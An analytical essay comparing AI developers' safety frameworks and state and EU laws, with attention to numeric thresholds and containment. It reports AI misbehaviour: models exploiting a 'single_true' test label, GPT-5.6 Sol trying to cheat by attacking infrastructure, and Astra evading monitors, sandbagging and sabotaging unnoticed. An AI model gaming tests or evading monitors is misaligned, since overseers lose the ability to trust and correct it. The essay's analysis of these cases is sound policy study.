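Anthropic's *Risk Report* for August 2026 describes the containment measures the company uses. Some monitor for problems after they occur, including during training and testing. Others can block an action before it does harm, such as security for the model weights, sandboxes (isolated environments in which a model can run), reviews of code changes, and classifiers that stop a model's actions during internal use. Anthropic also conducts a review before it starts using a new model internally.

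In its policy, Anthropic promises to keep its practices in line with what a Risk Report describes, or else to track and report noteworthy departures. So it can weaken a sandbox as long as it reports the change, usually in a later Risk Report. Anthropic also says it "should make a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase the risk.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the blog ai.rud.is, identifies what changed since the first Risk Report in February. Anthropic raised its rating for the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It kept its rating for automated research at "low", but with less confidence, because its models had become too capable for the best tests. It also disclosed that a gap in its classifiers had gone unnoticed for eleven months, and revised its view of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons.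 In its policy, Anthropic promises to maintain classifiers at least as robust as its original ones, but it sets no limit on how long a failure may go undetected.

Outsiders reviewed parts of the report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact what they wrote. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. The policy's formal review process lets reviewers publish anything except confidential information, so a veto would not fit it, but Anthropic does not have to use that process for every report.

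### The November determination

In an amendment to its stock-market prospectus, Anthropic announced that it had met the research threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the relevant passage. On October 26 the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its research until afterwards. On November 2 it added that this had happened in the past, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10 it said it had determined that the threshold had been met.

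Anthropic based the determination on its general pace of progress and on "what we expect from future models", not on its observations of current ones. A day earlier, in the technical report on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, the company had said that it did not think the model met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the earlier one concerns only that model, while the determination concerns the direction of the company's research.

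Anthropic's August report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner recounts that METR, which had seen a private version of the report, calculated from its figures that progress was 1.97 times as fast as before, very close to the threshold. If an ordinary year brings a ninefold gain, as in the policy's example, that pace gives a gain of about 76, compared with 81 at double the ordinary pace. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and at Anthropic still leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by July.

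By the autumn, METR's central estimate was at the threshold. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's finding that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. METR's range was 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace, which in the policy's example means a yearly gain of 17 to 729. Cotra, who had not seen the unredacted evidence, concluded on November 6 that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. The central estimate supports that conclusion, but the range is too wide to show whether the pace had doubled.

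Outsiders can check little of this. METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was withholding confidential information that could speed up other developers. That worry is reasonable at this threshold, since a detailed account of how AI speeds up research would help rivals do the same. According to Zinner, the redacted material included forecasts for future models, the kind of evidence on which the determination rests.

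A forecast is a useful trigger for the threshold because a company that waited for proof would act late. By the time a benchmark shows that progress has doubled, the research behind it is months old and its products may already be speeding up the next round. Anthropic admits that it noticed one acceleration only afterwards. But a forecast gives an outsider much less to examine than a test result does, and Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when.

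### What followed from the policy

The policy required very little of Anthropic straight away. The company said in the filing that it was "evaluating the implications" and that further reports would follow. Its next regular Risk Report is due by mid-February 2027, six months after the August one. The 30-day deadline for a separate analysis applies only if Anthropic determines that a model already in internal use poses significantly greater risks than those it has analysed before, so an expectation about future models does not trigger the deadline.

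It is unclear whether the determination activates the policy's other duties. Anthropic must obtain a full outside review when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and contains significant redactions. It defines such a model as one that it concludes "crosses the threshold" for automated research. But the threshold Anthropic says it has met concerns the pace of progress across many models, and the company has not said that any one model crosses it. On a strict reading, Anthropic could have met the threshold without having a highly capable model.

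The promise to delay has the same gap, though it also covers a model that Anthropic "will imminently develop". If the future models behind the forecast are close, Anthropic would meet that part of the condition but would still need clear evidence of its lead. The Responsible Scaling Officer decides how to interpret such passages, and the company could also amend them. Ghosts in the Machine's news briefing *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company said in the November 2 filing that it might rewrite the policy.

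The episode supports Karnofsky's complaint that the prospect of a pause had distorted Anthropic's judgment. Once crossing a threshold no longer risked a pause, the company was readier to admit that it had crossed one, and it did so based on expectations, before its own measurements had clearly reached the line. A prospectus also gives a company legal reasons to disclose its risks, which may partly explain the candour.

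### The actions of November 30

Twenty days after the determination, Amodei described several voluntary steps as early moves towards the legislation he wants, "steps which we hope to formalize over time". Three of them restrict what Anthropic does with its models. None is among the measures the policy lists for the research threshold.

| Action | Figure | Rule, trial or one-off decision? | Who can end it? |
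| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waiting period before new models help with capabilities research | 14 days for each model | Trial | Anthropic |
| Delay to pretraining of the next model | At least 6 weeks | One-off decision | Anthropic, which may also extend it |
| Pause in model launches | None reported | One-off decision, as far as reported | Anthropic |

The waiting period comes closest to a quantitative commitment on containment. Under the terms quoted in Häggström (2026), *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier of capabilities" before using it in research meant to make later models more capable. Applying this limit requires no estimate of harm, and someone with access to the company's logs could check whether staff had complied.

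The wording still has gaps. Anthropic decides which models advance the frontier, and might decide that a modest upgrade does not. The 14 days begin "after training", so on a literal reading the company could use an unfinished version before then. The exemption for safety research is sensible, but a better method of training or testing models often improves capabilities as well as safety.

Amodei wants the law to require a much longer wait, "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", which an agency could increase substantially, according to a passage that appears in Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Anthropic's own wait is less than a quarter of the 60-day figure. The difference makes commercial sense because a law would also delay Anthropic's rivals, which its own trial does not.

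Häggström calls the promise "lame". He supposes, optimistically, that six more generations of Claude models will follow once self-improvement takes off. Waiting 14 days for each would add up to 84 days, and even that overstates the delay, because researchers can keep working with the previous model. If a new model made research 1.5 times as fast, the work researchers do during the 14-day wait would have taken a little over nine days with the new model, so they lose less than five days. Over six generations, the loss is 28 days.

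Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, reaches similar figures with a detailed model. If companies kept up a 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid self-improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by about three and a half to five months, on the generous assumption that it applied to every small improvement in the models. These are the middle values of very wide ranges. Lifland thinks the trial is worthwhile, partly because it lets a company practise the method.

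Anthropic could end the trial more easily than it could change its policy. The waiting period does not appear in version 3.4, so the company's rules on amendments do not cover it. Anthropic could drop it without the board's approval or an entry in the policy's changelog. The embedded evaluators might notice, but they have no power to keep the trial going.

Anthropic postponed pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that Anthropic had decided its next generation of models called for "a higher standard of alignment and security" than it then had. The company mainly wanted to improve alignment and the protection of the model weights, and was not responding to an incident.

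This would have counted as a pause under the 2023 policy, and Anthropic chose it when no rule required it, which is evidence of good faith. But the explanation gives a minimum length and a purpose but doesn't specify how secure the weights must be before training begins, so Anthropic could start in January with the work half done or wait until March, and either would be consistent with its announcement.

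How much the delay matters depends on its purpose. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in such a close race, and if rivals are three months behind, Anthropic loses almost half its lead. Lifland's model suggests that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because the company's other research continues, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Both can be right, since a delay can shrink the company's lead without slowing the field much. The delay could still be valuable if Anthropic uses the time to make its weights harder to steal, a benefit neither estimate measures.

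One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might just have finished pretraining some models and need its computers for later stages of training anyway. Another reader replied that someone would blow the whistle if the company used the announcement as cover for racing ahead. Employees might, but the people who knew about OpenAI's 20% promise spoke up too late to help the team waiting for its chips. An outsider could settle whether the delay was real by comparing Anthropic's training schedule before and after the decision.

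The pause in launches is the least defined of the three. Lotz lists "pausing model launches" among the voluntary practices that Amodei described, but gives no length, list of models or condition for resuming. Anthropic had released Mythos 5.2 only three weeks earlier, so a short pause might affect it little. A pause also restricts public use of a model but lets the company's own staff keep using it. That could do much to prevent misuse by criminals, but the automated research covered by Anthropic's threshold takes place inside the company, where only the 14-day wait applies.

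## The numbers in the policies of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta and Microsoft

Of Anthropic's main rivals, OpenAI has faced the most serious test of its safety policy. In August 2026 it concluded that a model it was developing might have reached the policy's highest danger level. At that level, OpenAI must halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. The other companies' policies contain comparable rules, but only xAI's makes release depend on a stated test score.

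OpenAI works under two documents, the Preparedness Framework and the Frontier Governance Framework. Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework dates from April 15, 2025. OpenAI was rewriting it in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), but in November the company was still rating new models by version 2's categories and levels. The Frontier Governance Framework, from May 28, 2026, explains how OpenAI complies with laws in California and the European Union. OpenAI's announcement of it (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of the company's approach to the most serious risks. The Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta and Microsoft texts discussed below date from 2025, and later amendments may have changed their details.

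### "High" and "Critical" at OpenAI

OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. To be tracked, an ability must offer a plausible and measurable route to severe harm that did not exist without advanced AI, and the harm must be immediate or irreversible. A model is High if it significantly increases an existing danger, and Critical if it creates a new kind of danger.

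| Ability | High | Critical |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biological and chemical | Gives novices meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the engineering of a biological threat without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a broad goal |
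| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Works as a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

Only the last entry contains a figure that could decide a model's level. The year 2021 specifies what to compare the model with, but OpenAI must still judge how much help is "meaningful".

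The one-fifth rule is precise but would apply late. In OpenAI's example, an improvement as large as the one from its o1 model to o3 takes only four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace. If "several months" means three, OpenAI would have built three new generations of models before it met the condition. OpenAI calls this condition a lagging indicator. The other condition, a superhuman research scientist, could apply earlier, but it has no figure.

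Before release, a model rated High needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It also needs strong security while OpenAI is developing it. A model rated High for cybersecurity also needs safeguards against its own misbehavior before OpenAI uses it internally on a large scale. A model rated High for self-improvement needs only the security controls.

At the Critical level, safeguards must be in place during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release the model. This is the stronger containment rule, because a model can escape or sabotage its developer's work without ever reaching a customer. The framework's appendices cover only the High standard, listing possible measures such as cutting off internet access, limiting a model's credentials and recording its actions in a database nobody can edit. OpenAI left the Critical standard for later, so in 2025 nobody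 outside the company could know what would allow development to resume after a halt.

OpenAI also requires itself to choose a metric for each safeguard and an "efficacy threshold" that the safeguard must meet, but its framework doesn't give values for these thresholds. If OpenAI promised, for example, that professional testers would get past its filters in no more than one in 1,000 attempts, an outsider could repeat the test. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the new version, says it is "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" and objects that nobody could judge the level of security from such general principles.

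OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses, makes all final decisions, including whether to accept any remaining risk. The company's leaders appoint the members of the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms and can decide without the group. A committee of the board can review the leaders' decisions and the full board can reverse them, but no one outside OpenAI has a vote.

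### The thresholds in OpenAI's biology tests

OpenAI does use numbers when it applies the framework. Its automated tests have "indicative thresholds", scores chosen in advance to signal that a model may have reached a level. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the thresholds and results for biology.

| What the test measures | Level | Threshold | Astra's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
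| Troubleshooting virology experiments | High | 31% | 63.11% |
| Correcting errors in published laboratory protocols | High | 54% | 45.37% |
| Practical knowledge, by multiple choice | High | 80% | 90.00% |
| Correcting errors in unpublished protocols | High | 36.4% | 63.46% |
| Predicting how well variants of a virus shell package | Critical | 0.60 | 0.528 |
| Predicting the effects of mutations in a human protein | Critical | 0.60 | 0.40 |
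| Predicting which cells coronaviruses can enter | Critical | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Predicting mutations as a bacterial virus and its host evolve | Critical | 9.40 or lower | 12.58 |

OpenAI based the High thresholds on human expert performance. On the virology test, 36 experts averaged 22.1%, and a score of 30.8% put an expert at the 78th percentile. OpenAI rounded that score to 31% and used it as an estimate of the 80th percentile. Astra exceeded three of the four High thresholds and none of the Critical ones, so OpenAI treated it as High.

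The High scores count a refusal to answer as a success, because a model that refuses may still know the answer. This can decide the result. On the 60-question multiple-choice test, Astra answered 38 questions correctly, or 63.33%, which is below the threshold. Counting the 16 questions it declined to answer properly as successes brings the total to 54, or 90%. OpenAI's method is cautious, but an outsider would need to know about it to compare the score with another company's.

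These numbers inform the rating but do not determine it. The framework does not specify how many thresholds a model must cross to reach a level, and the final decision is a "holistic judgment". OpenAI can also change the tests without amending the framework. In the system card, it retired two of its three Critical biology tests and added three new ones, whose provisional thresholds are based on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts.

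The change made no difference to the outcome for Astra, which was also far below the old thresholds. It scored 0% on one retired test, against a threshold of 30%, and 11.27% on the other, against 90%. OpenAI also had a good reason to replace the first test. Each question offered five candidates, only one of which was correct, and the number of correct ones was meant to be hidden from the models. Some earlier versions of the model inferred this number from a label in the testing software that contained "single_true".

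For AI self-improvement, OpenAI tested Astra on 41 real bugs from its own research experiments, which had taken experienced staff hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78.05%, or 32 of the 41. OpenAI reported that this was below its threshold for High, but the text of the system card does not include the threshold, so readers cannot tell how close Astra came to it.

### What the Frontier Governance Framework adds

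The newer document covers two further dangers, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and sorts most dangers into three tiers. It also includes the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses in a single incident, a much lower threshold than the Preparedness Framework's thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars.

OpenAI's cyber tiers contain no quantities, although OpenAI calls them "measurable thresholds" and says the system seeks to quantify what models can do. Tiers 2 and 3 for cyberattacks repeat the High and Critical definitions almost word for word, and the lowest tier covers both help equivalent to public resources and some material assistance with known methods.

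Under its release rule, OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable levels" unless it adds safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk. OpenAI says it considers both the probability and the scale of harm, but it doesn't give an acceptable value for either. Suppose it estimated a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance that a model would contribute to an incident with 60 deaths. The incident would be large enough to count, but the document gives no way to tell whether that probability would be acceptable.

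The other figures are procedural. OpenAI must publish material changes to the document within 30 days of making them, review all of it at least every 12 months, and decide every six months whether to update its reports on its most capable models. It can skip an update if it plans to release a more capable model within a month.

On containment, the document is narrower than the Preparedness Framework. It applies to models that OpenAI has released, and to models used internally only in some cases, where the concern is that a model could get around human oversight. It does not repeat the rule on halting development, but it adds a description of how a model might escape control. At Tier 2, a model can "reliably evade detection" even when a variety of detection methods are used, including monitoring of its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it acts). At Tier 3, it can also acquire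 resources while people are trying to stop it. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except those for self-improvement.

### Astra and the Critical level

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI said for the first time that a model might be Critical. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) states that the company could not rule out that level for Astra, an upcoming model. The Preparedness Framework covers models that OpenAI forecasts will reach Critical as well as those that already have, so the company did not need to be certain before adding safeguards.

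It paused the Astra activities that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and let others continue. Those requirements included isolated test environments, restricted network and tool access, and encrypted model weights. Automated monitors began checking Astra's reasoning and actions whenever it used tools.

As of August 18, many activities were still on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes "great cost and delays" to its research and estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power that the monitored activity needs.

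The same post contains the 30-minute limit on deliberating over an alarm. OpenAI separately aims to raise the alarm within 30 minutes of its systems detecting something worrying, so a dangerous process could run for about an hour before anyone had to pause it. Neither figure appears in the Preparedness Framework, and OpenAI describes the target for raising the alarm as part of its "current implementation", so it can change both without amending its policy.

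OpenAI concluded on September 1 that Astra was Critical and released it on September 3.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
| --- | --- |
| After the July break-in at Hugging Face | Paused some advanced training for two weeks, including some of Astra's |
| August 7 | Announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating and paused non-compliant work on Astra |
| August 18 | Kept its largest planned training run on hold |
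| August 28 | Restarted that run under new requirements |
| September 1 | Rated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
| September 3 | Released Astra |

Whether OpenAI followed its rule depends on what "halt further development" means. Read literally, the rule required OpenAI to stop all development of Astra on August 7, or at the latest when it was sure of the rating, unless it had specified a Critical standard by then. OpenAI could reply that the controls it announced that day were the standard. The halt could then have ended the same day for any work that already complied. OpenAI described the controls in blog posts, and its published framework had no Critical standard to compare them with.

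The longest stoppages also had a different cause. The two-week pause followed the Hugging Face incident, which did not involve Astra, and the delay to the largest run came from the same effort to make training more secure. So an accident slowed OpenAI down at least as much as the capability threshold did. The threshold still mattered, because after August 7 OpenAI extended its monitoring from training and testing to every use of Astra with tools, and applied its strictest security requirements to the model.

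### How OpenAI reached the rating

No single score made Astra Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) cites a perfect result on a test of turning known flaws in browser software into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra had seen some of these flaws in training, so it built a second test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws.

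OpenAI's experts then gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and asked it to break in, without offering any ideas. After 29 hours it broke into a version that lacked some of the usual protections, and after another 12 hours it had broken into the official release. It also took full control of a well-defended operating system within 12 hours, starting from an ordinary user's account.

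Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for cyber risks, found more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But it solved none of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a "fully hardened" target.

The definition of Critical requires success against "many hardened" systems, and OpenAI could have used Irregular's results to argue that Astra fell short, since one browser and one operating system are not obviously "many". It chose the stricter rating, which brought extra costs and an unwelcome headline. This is good evidence that a vague threshold can work when a company is inclined to be cautious. A company in more of a hurry could have reached the opposite conclusion from the same results without breaking the rule.

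OpenAI had less evidence for its decision that the safeguards were sufficient. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of cyber requests designed to trick models into helping, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate filters might have stopped the requests that Astra didn't refuse. Four outside companies tried to find serious ways around the whole system and reported none that met OpenAI's criteria.

In another test, OpenAI gave models extremely hard hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 56% of cases and Astra in none. OpenAI later added a warning to the system card that such results do not establish the model's reliability in other settings.

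OpenAI had made monitoring one of its main safeguards, but Astra, the model it was releasing, was harder to monitor than its predecessor. Astra was better at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI instructed it to evade the company's monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it could sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed. OpenAI found no sign that it hid messages in innocent-looking text.

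The Frontier Governance Framework places a model at Tier 2 for loss of control if it can evade detection "reliably" and work at roughly the level of a human expert. Some of Astra's evasion worked only "sometimes". Nobody outside OpenAI can say how often a model must succeed for "sometimes" to become "reliably", so the tier offers little protection against a gradual decline in detection. A limit such as "monitors must catch at least 95 of 100 attempts at sabotage" would have required OpenAI to explain itself or delay.

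The Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation and OpenAI's leaders judged the safeguards sufficient, as the framework provides. OpenAI published a summary of the internal report behind the decision but withheld details that might help attackers. This exception is reasonable for cyber safeguards, but readers must therefore take the most important judgment largely on trust.

### The ratings in November

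On November 17, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a companion model, GPT-6.2 Sol. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated both Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry. Eight weeks earlier, it had launched GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper alternative to Astra, with only a High cybersecurity rating. The same Critical rating had delayed Astra in August.

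GPT-6.2 Astra also reached High for self-improvement, unlike the first Astra. Under version 2, the rating requires High security controls, which the model already needed because of its cyber abilities. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that by the time a model reached this rating, the company would need to have made "significant progress" on the safety research, operations and security that a Critical model would require. It did not define that phrase, so the new rating does not automatically slow anything down.

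### Google DeepMind's critical capability levels

Google DeepMind's equivalent of OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds is the critical capability level, the level of ability at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if the company took no precautions. The Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 defines these levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research. The company runs early-warning tests and sets their alert thresholds low enough to leave time to respond before a model reaches a critical capability level.

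Once a model reaches a capability level, Google DeepMind must write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal governance body must approve the safety case before general release. If the capability level concerns AI research, the company also reviews large-scale use of the model inside Google. It recommends stronger protection for the weights of models that reach these capability levels, up to the fourth of RAND's five security levels for a model that could automate research.

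A model reaches Google DeepMind's cyber level when it gives attackers enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Google DeepMind doesn't give a value for expected harm, although using a quantity makes its wording look more mathematical than OpenAI's. The phrase also has at least two meanings. Suppose a model raises the yearly chance of a $10 billion cyberattack by one percentage point, which adds $100 million a year in expected harm. The model has probably crossed the threshold if "severe scale" describes the attack, but $100 million may be too little if it describes the expected harm.

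The level for automating research is closer to something an outsider could test. A model reaches it if it can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at a roughly comparable total cost. An auditor could compare the costs, but deciding whether the model had done all of a team's work would still take judgment.

In the first version of its framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate its models each time effective compute grew sixfold and after every three months of fine-tuning (later training that adapts a model). The 2025 version calls for regular testing without those intervals. The old figures only set the timing of tests, but someone with the training records could have used them to check whether the company had missed one.

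### xAI's numerical limits

xAI's August 2025 Risk Management Framework sets two numerical conditions for releasing a model. The model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions, such as requests for help with biological or chemical weapons. It must also lie less than half the time on MASK, a public benchmark.

xAI's limits meet the requirement that a measured value determine what a company may do, which most rival policies do not. If a model answers 6% of the restricted questions, xAI should not release it, whatever its executives think of the risk. But xAI chooses the questions and runs the test, so it could lower the score by choosing questions the model is more likely to refuse.

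The first limit mainly measures refusals. It does not show whether the model could help make a weapon if it stopped refusing, or whether a thief could copy its weights. It is also a loose limit on misuse. If a model answers 4% of restricted questions and each attempt is independent, someone who asks 50 times has an 87% chance of getting at least one answer. Real attempts are not independent. A trick that fails once will often fail again, but people looking for help with a weapon can also learn which tricks work.

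Researchers at the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI created MASK, so outsiders can run it if they have access to the model. The test first establishes what a model believes, then pressures the model to say something else. For example, a model that believes a product is faulty might have to write as the manufacturer's spokesperson. If the model contradicts its own belief, that counts as a lie.

xAI uses this to address loss of control, on the reasoning that people will find it easier to supervise an honest model. That is sensible as far as it goes. However, a model could lie in 49 of 100 cases and still pass, and an honest model could be dangerous if it had access to the wrong computers. Neither limit requires xAI to isolate a model during development. They restrict release, which is a form of containment, but they do so on the basis of what the model says rather than what it can do.

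### Meta and Microsoft

Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 has the plainest instruction to stop. If a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario and Meta cannot reduce the risk, Meta must stop developing it. Meta must also restrict access to a small number of experts and protect the model against theft as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable. If the model would provide significant help without fully enabling the scenario, Meta may keep working on it but must not release it until it has lowered the risk.

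Meta starts from specific disasters and asks whether the model would make them possible, which keeps attention on harm instead of test scores. Its policy has no numerical trigger, and the word "uniquely" makes the answer depend on other companies. If a rival had already released a model that enabled the same attack, Meta could argue that its own model did not uniquely enable it, without needing a separate competitor clause like OpenAI's. The qualification about commercial practicability also weakens the security rule in the case where a theft would do the most damage.

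Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework, also from February 2025, contains a written commitment similar to Suleyman's later promise to stop. Microsoft tests its most capable models for signs of dangerous ability in weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous action. If these tests suggest a problem, the company assesses the model more closely and rates the risk low, medium, high or critical. It must pause development and deployment if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate.

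That covers more than a rule about release alone would, but Microsoft's executives decide what is sufficient, and the framework sets no score that they would have to follow. Nvidia rates models from 1 to 5, but the numbers are labels for descriptions of risk, so a model rated 4 is not measurably twice as dangerous as one rated 2.

| Company | What triggers action? | Does a measured value decide? | What must the company do? | Who decides? |
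| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, High | A described ability | No; test scores inform the judgment | Add safeguards before release and strengthen security | OpenAI's leaders; the board can reverse their decisions |
| OpenAI, Critical | A described ability, or AI progress at five times the 2024 pace | Only for the pace of progress | Halt until it has specified safeguards, then apply them during development | The same |
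| Google DeepMind | A critical capability level | No | Make a safety case before general release | An internal governance body |
| xAI | Answers to restricted questions; lies on MASK | Yes: below 1 in 20 and below 1 in 2 | Meet both limits before release | xAI, which runs the tests |
| Meta | A model that would uniquely enable a catastrophe | No | Stop development if it cannot reduce the risk | Meta |
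| Microsoft | A risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate | No | Pause development and deployment | Microsoft's executives |

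## What laws, government agreements and courts can enforce

Under almost all of these policies, the company decides whether it has kept its commitments. Outsiders can gain power over that decision in two main ways. A legislature can require the company to keep its promises, so that breaking one is unlawful in itself. Or the company can make a promise to people whom the law protects against deception, such as customers and investors, and face a legal claim if the promise was false. The difference matters for containment because laws against deception don't require a company to promise anything, so a developer that openly admits it has no plan for controlling its models would not violate them by doing so.

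### California's SB 53

California took the first approach in its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026. *California SB 53 September 2025* (State of California, 2025) requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

This duty applies to a developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. The developer and its affiliates must also have had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. These thresholds are quantitative and binding, but a company that crosses them has to publish documents and report incidents, not isolate a model.

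The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects. Several concern containment, including the security of unreleased weights, the response to safety incidents, and the risk that models in internal use will get around oversight. Another subject is the thresholds the developer uses to identify dangerous capabilities. The developer chooses those thresholds, and the act does not require them to be numerical or low.

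Because California's SB 53 requires companies to "comply with" their own frameworks, the promises in those frameworks are enforceable. Suppose a company promises that any model completing 10 of 50 test attacks on networks will stay on isolated machines. Nobody could enforce that promise if it appeared only on a company blog. If it were in the company's SB 53 framework and the company then connected such a model to the internet, the attorney general could sue. The act leaves it to companies, however, to set any numerical limit. xAI's limits on restricted questions and lying would become enforceable in the same way if xAI included them in the framework it publishes under the act.

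A company can also change its framework without anyone's permission, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Suppose a model completes 12 of the 50 attacks on March 1. The company could raise the limit to 20 on March 2, connect the model to the internet on March 3 and publish the change on April 1. On a literal reading, it would have complied with its framework throughout. The act bans materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, so the company would take a legal risk if it invented a reason for the change, but not if it truthfully said that the old limit had become inconvenient.

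Only the attorney general can seek penalties for breaking a framework, and the maximum is $1 million per violation. A company with yearly revenue of $50 billion takes in that much about every ten minutes. The act doesn't define how to count violations, so a court might treat a month of non-compliance as one violation or as thirty.

To enforce a framework, the state also has to know when a company has broken it. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The public cannot see these summaries. Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets or security, but must keep the unredacted version for five years.

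Employees may be a better source of information. The act bars a developer from punishing staff who work on these risks for reporting a violation by the company to the attorney general, and from using a contract to keep them quiet. If such an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the disclosure contributed to it, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure. OpenAI's staff had no such law in 2024, when some of them feared losing their shares. An employee with access to the test logs could now lawfully report that the company had connected the model from the example to the internet.

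### Fifty people and a billion dollars

SB 53 contains the figures that people most often mistake for a limit on AI risk. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also cause the harm in one of three ways:

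- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- by evading the control of its developer or user.

These figures determine which risks a framework has to address, but they don't limit how likely those incidents may be. Suppose one developer estimates a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 that its models will cause such an incident, and another estimates 1 in 20. The second estimate is 500 times the first, but the definition does not forbid either level of risk. Each developer must describe how it manages the risk and then do what it has described.

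The definition also leaves out harm that builds up gradually. If a model carried out 100 separate thefts of $50 million each, they would total $5 billion, but no single incident would come near the threshold.

### New York and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to the law firm Davis Polk, Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's act. The RAISE Act has the same thresholds for computing power and revenue as California's act, nearly the same definition of catastrophe, and the same duty to comply with a published framework.

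New York's RAISE Act is stricter than California's law in some respects. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can make regulations, so New York could add detail without passing another law. But the act has no whistleblower protections and does not let private citizens sue.

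The European Union's AI Act goes further than either state law. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025, but a developer that doesn't sign must show in another way that it complies with the act.

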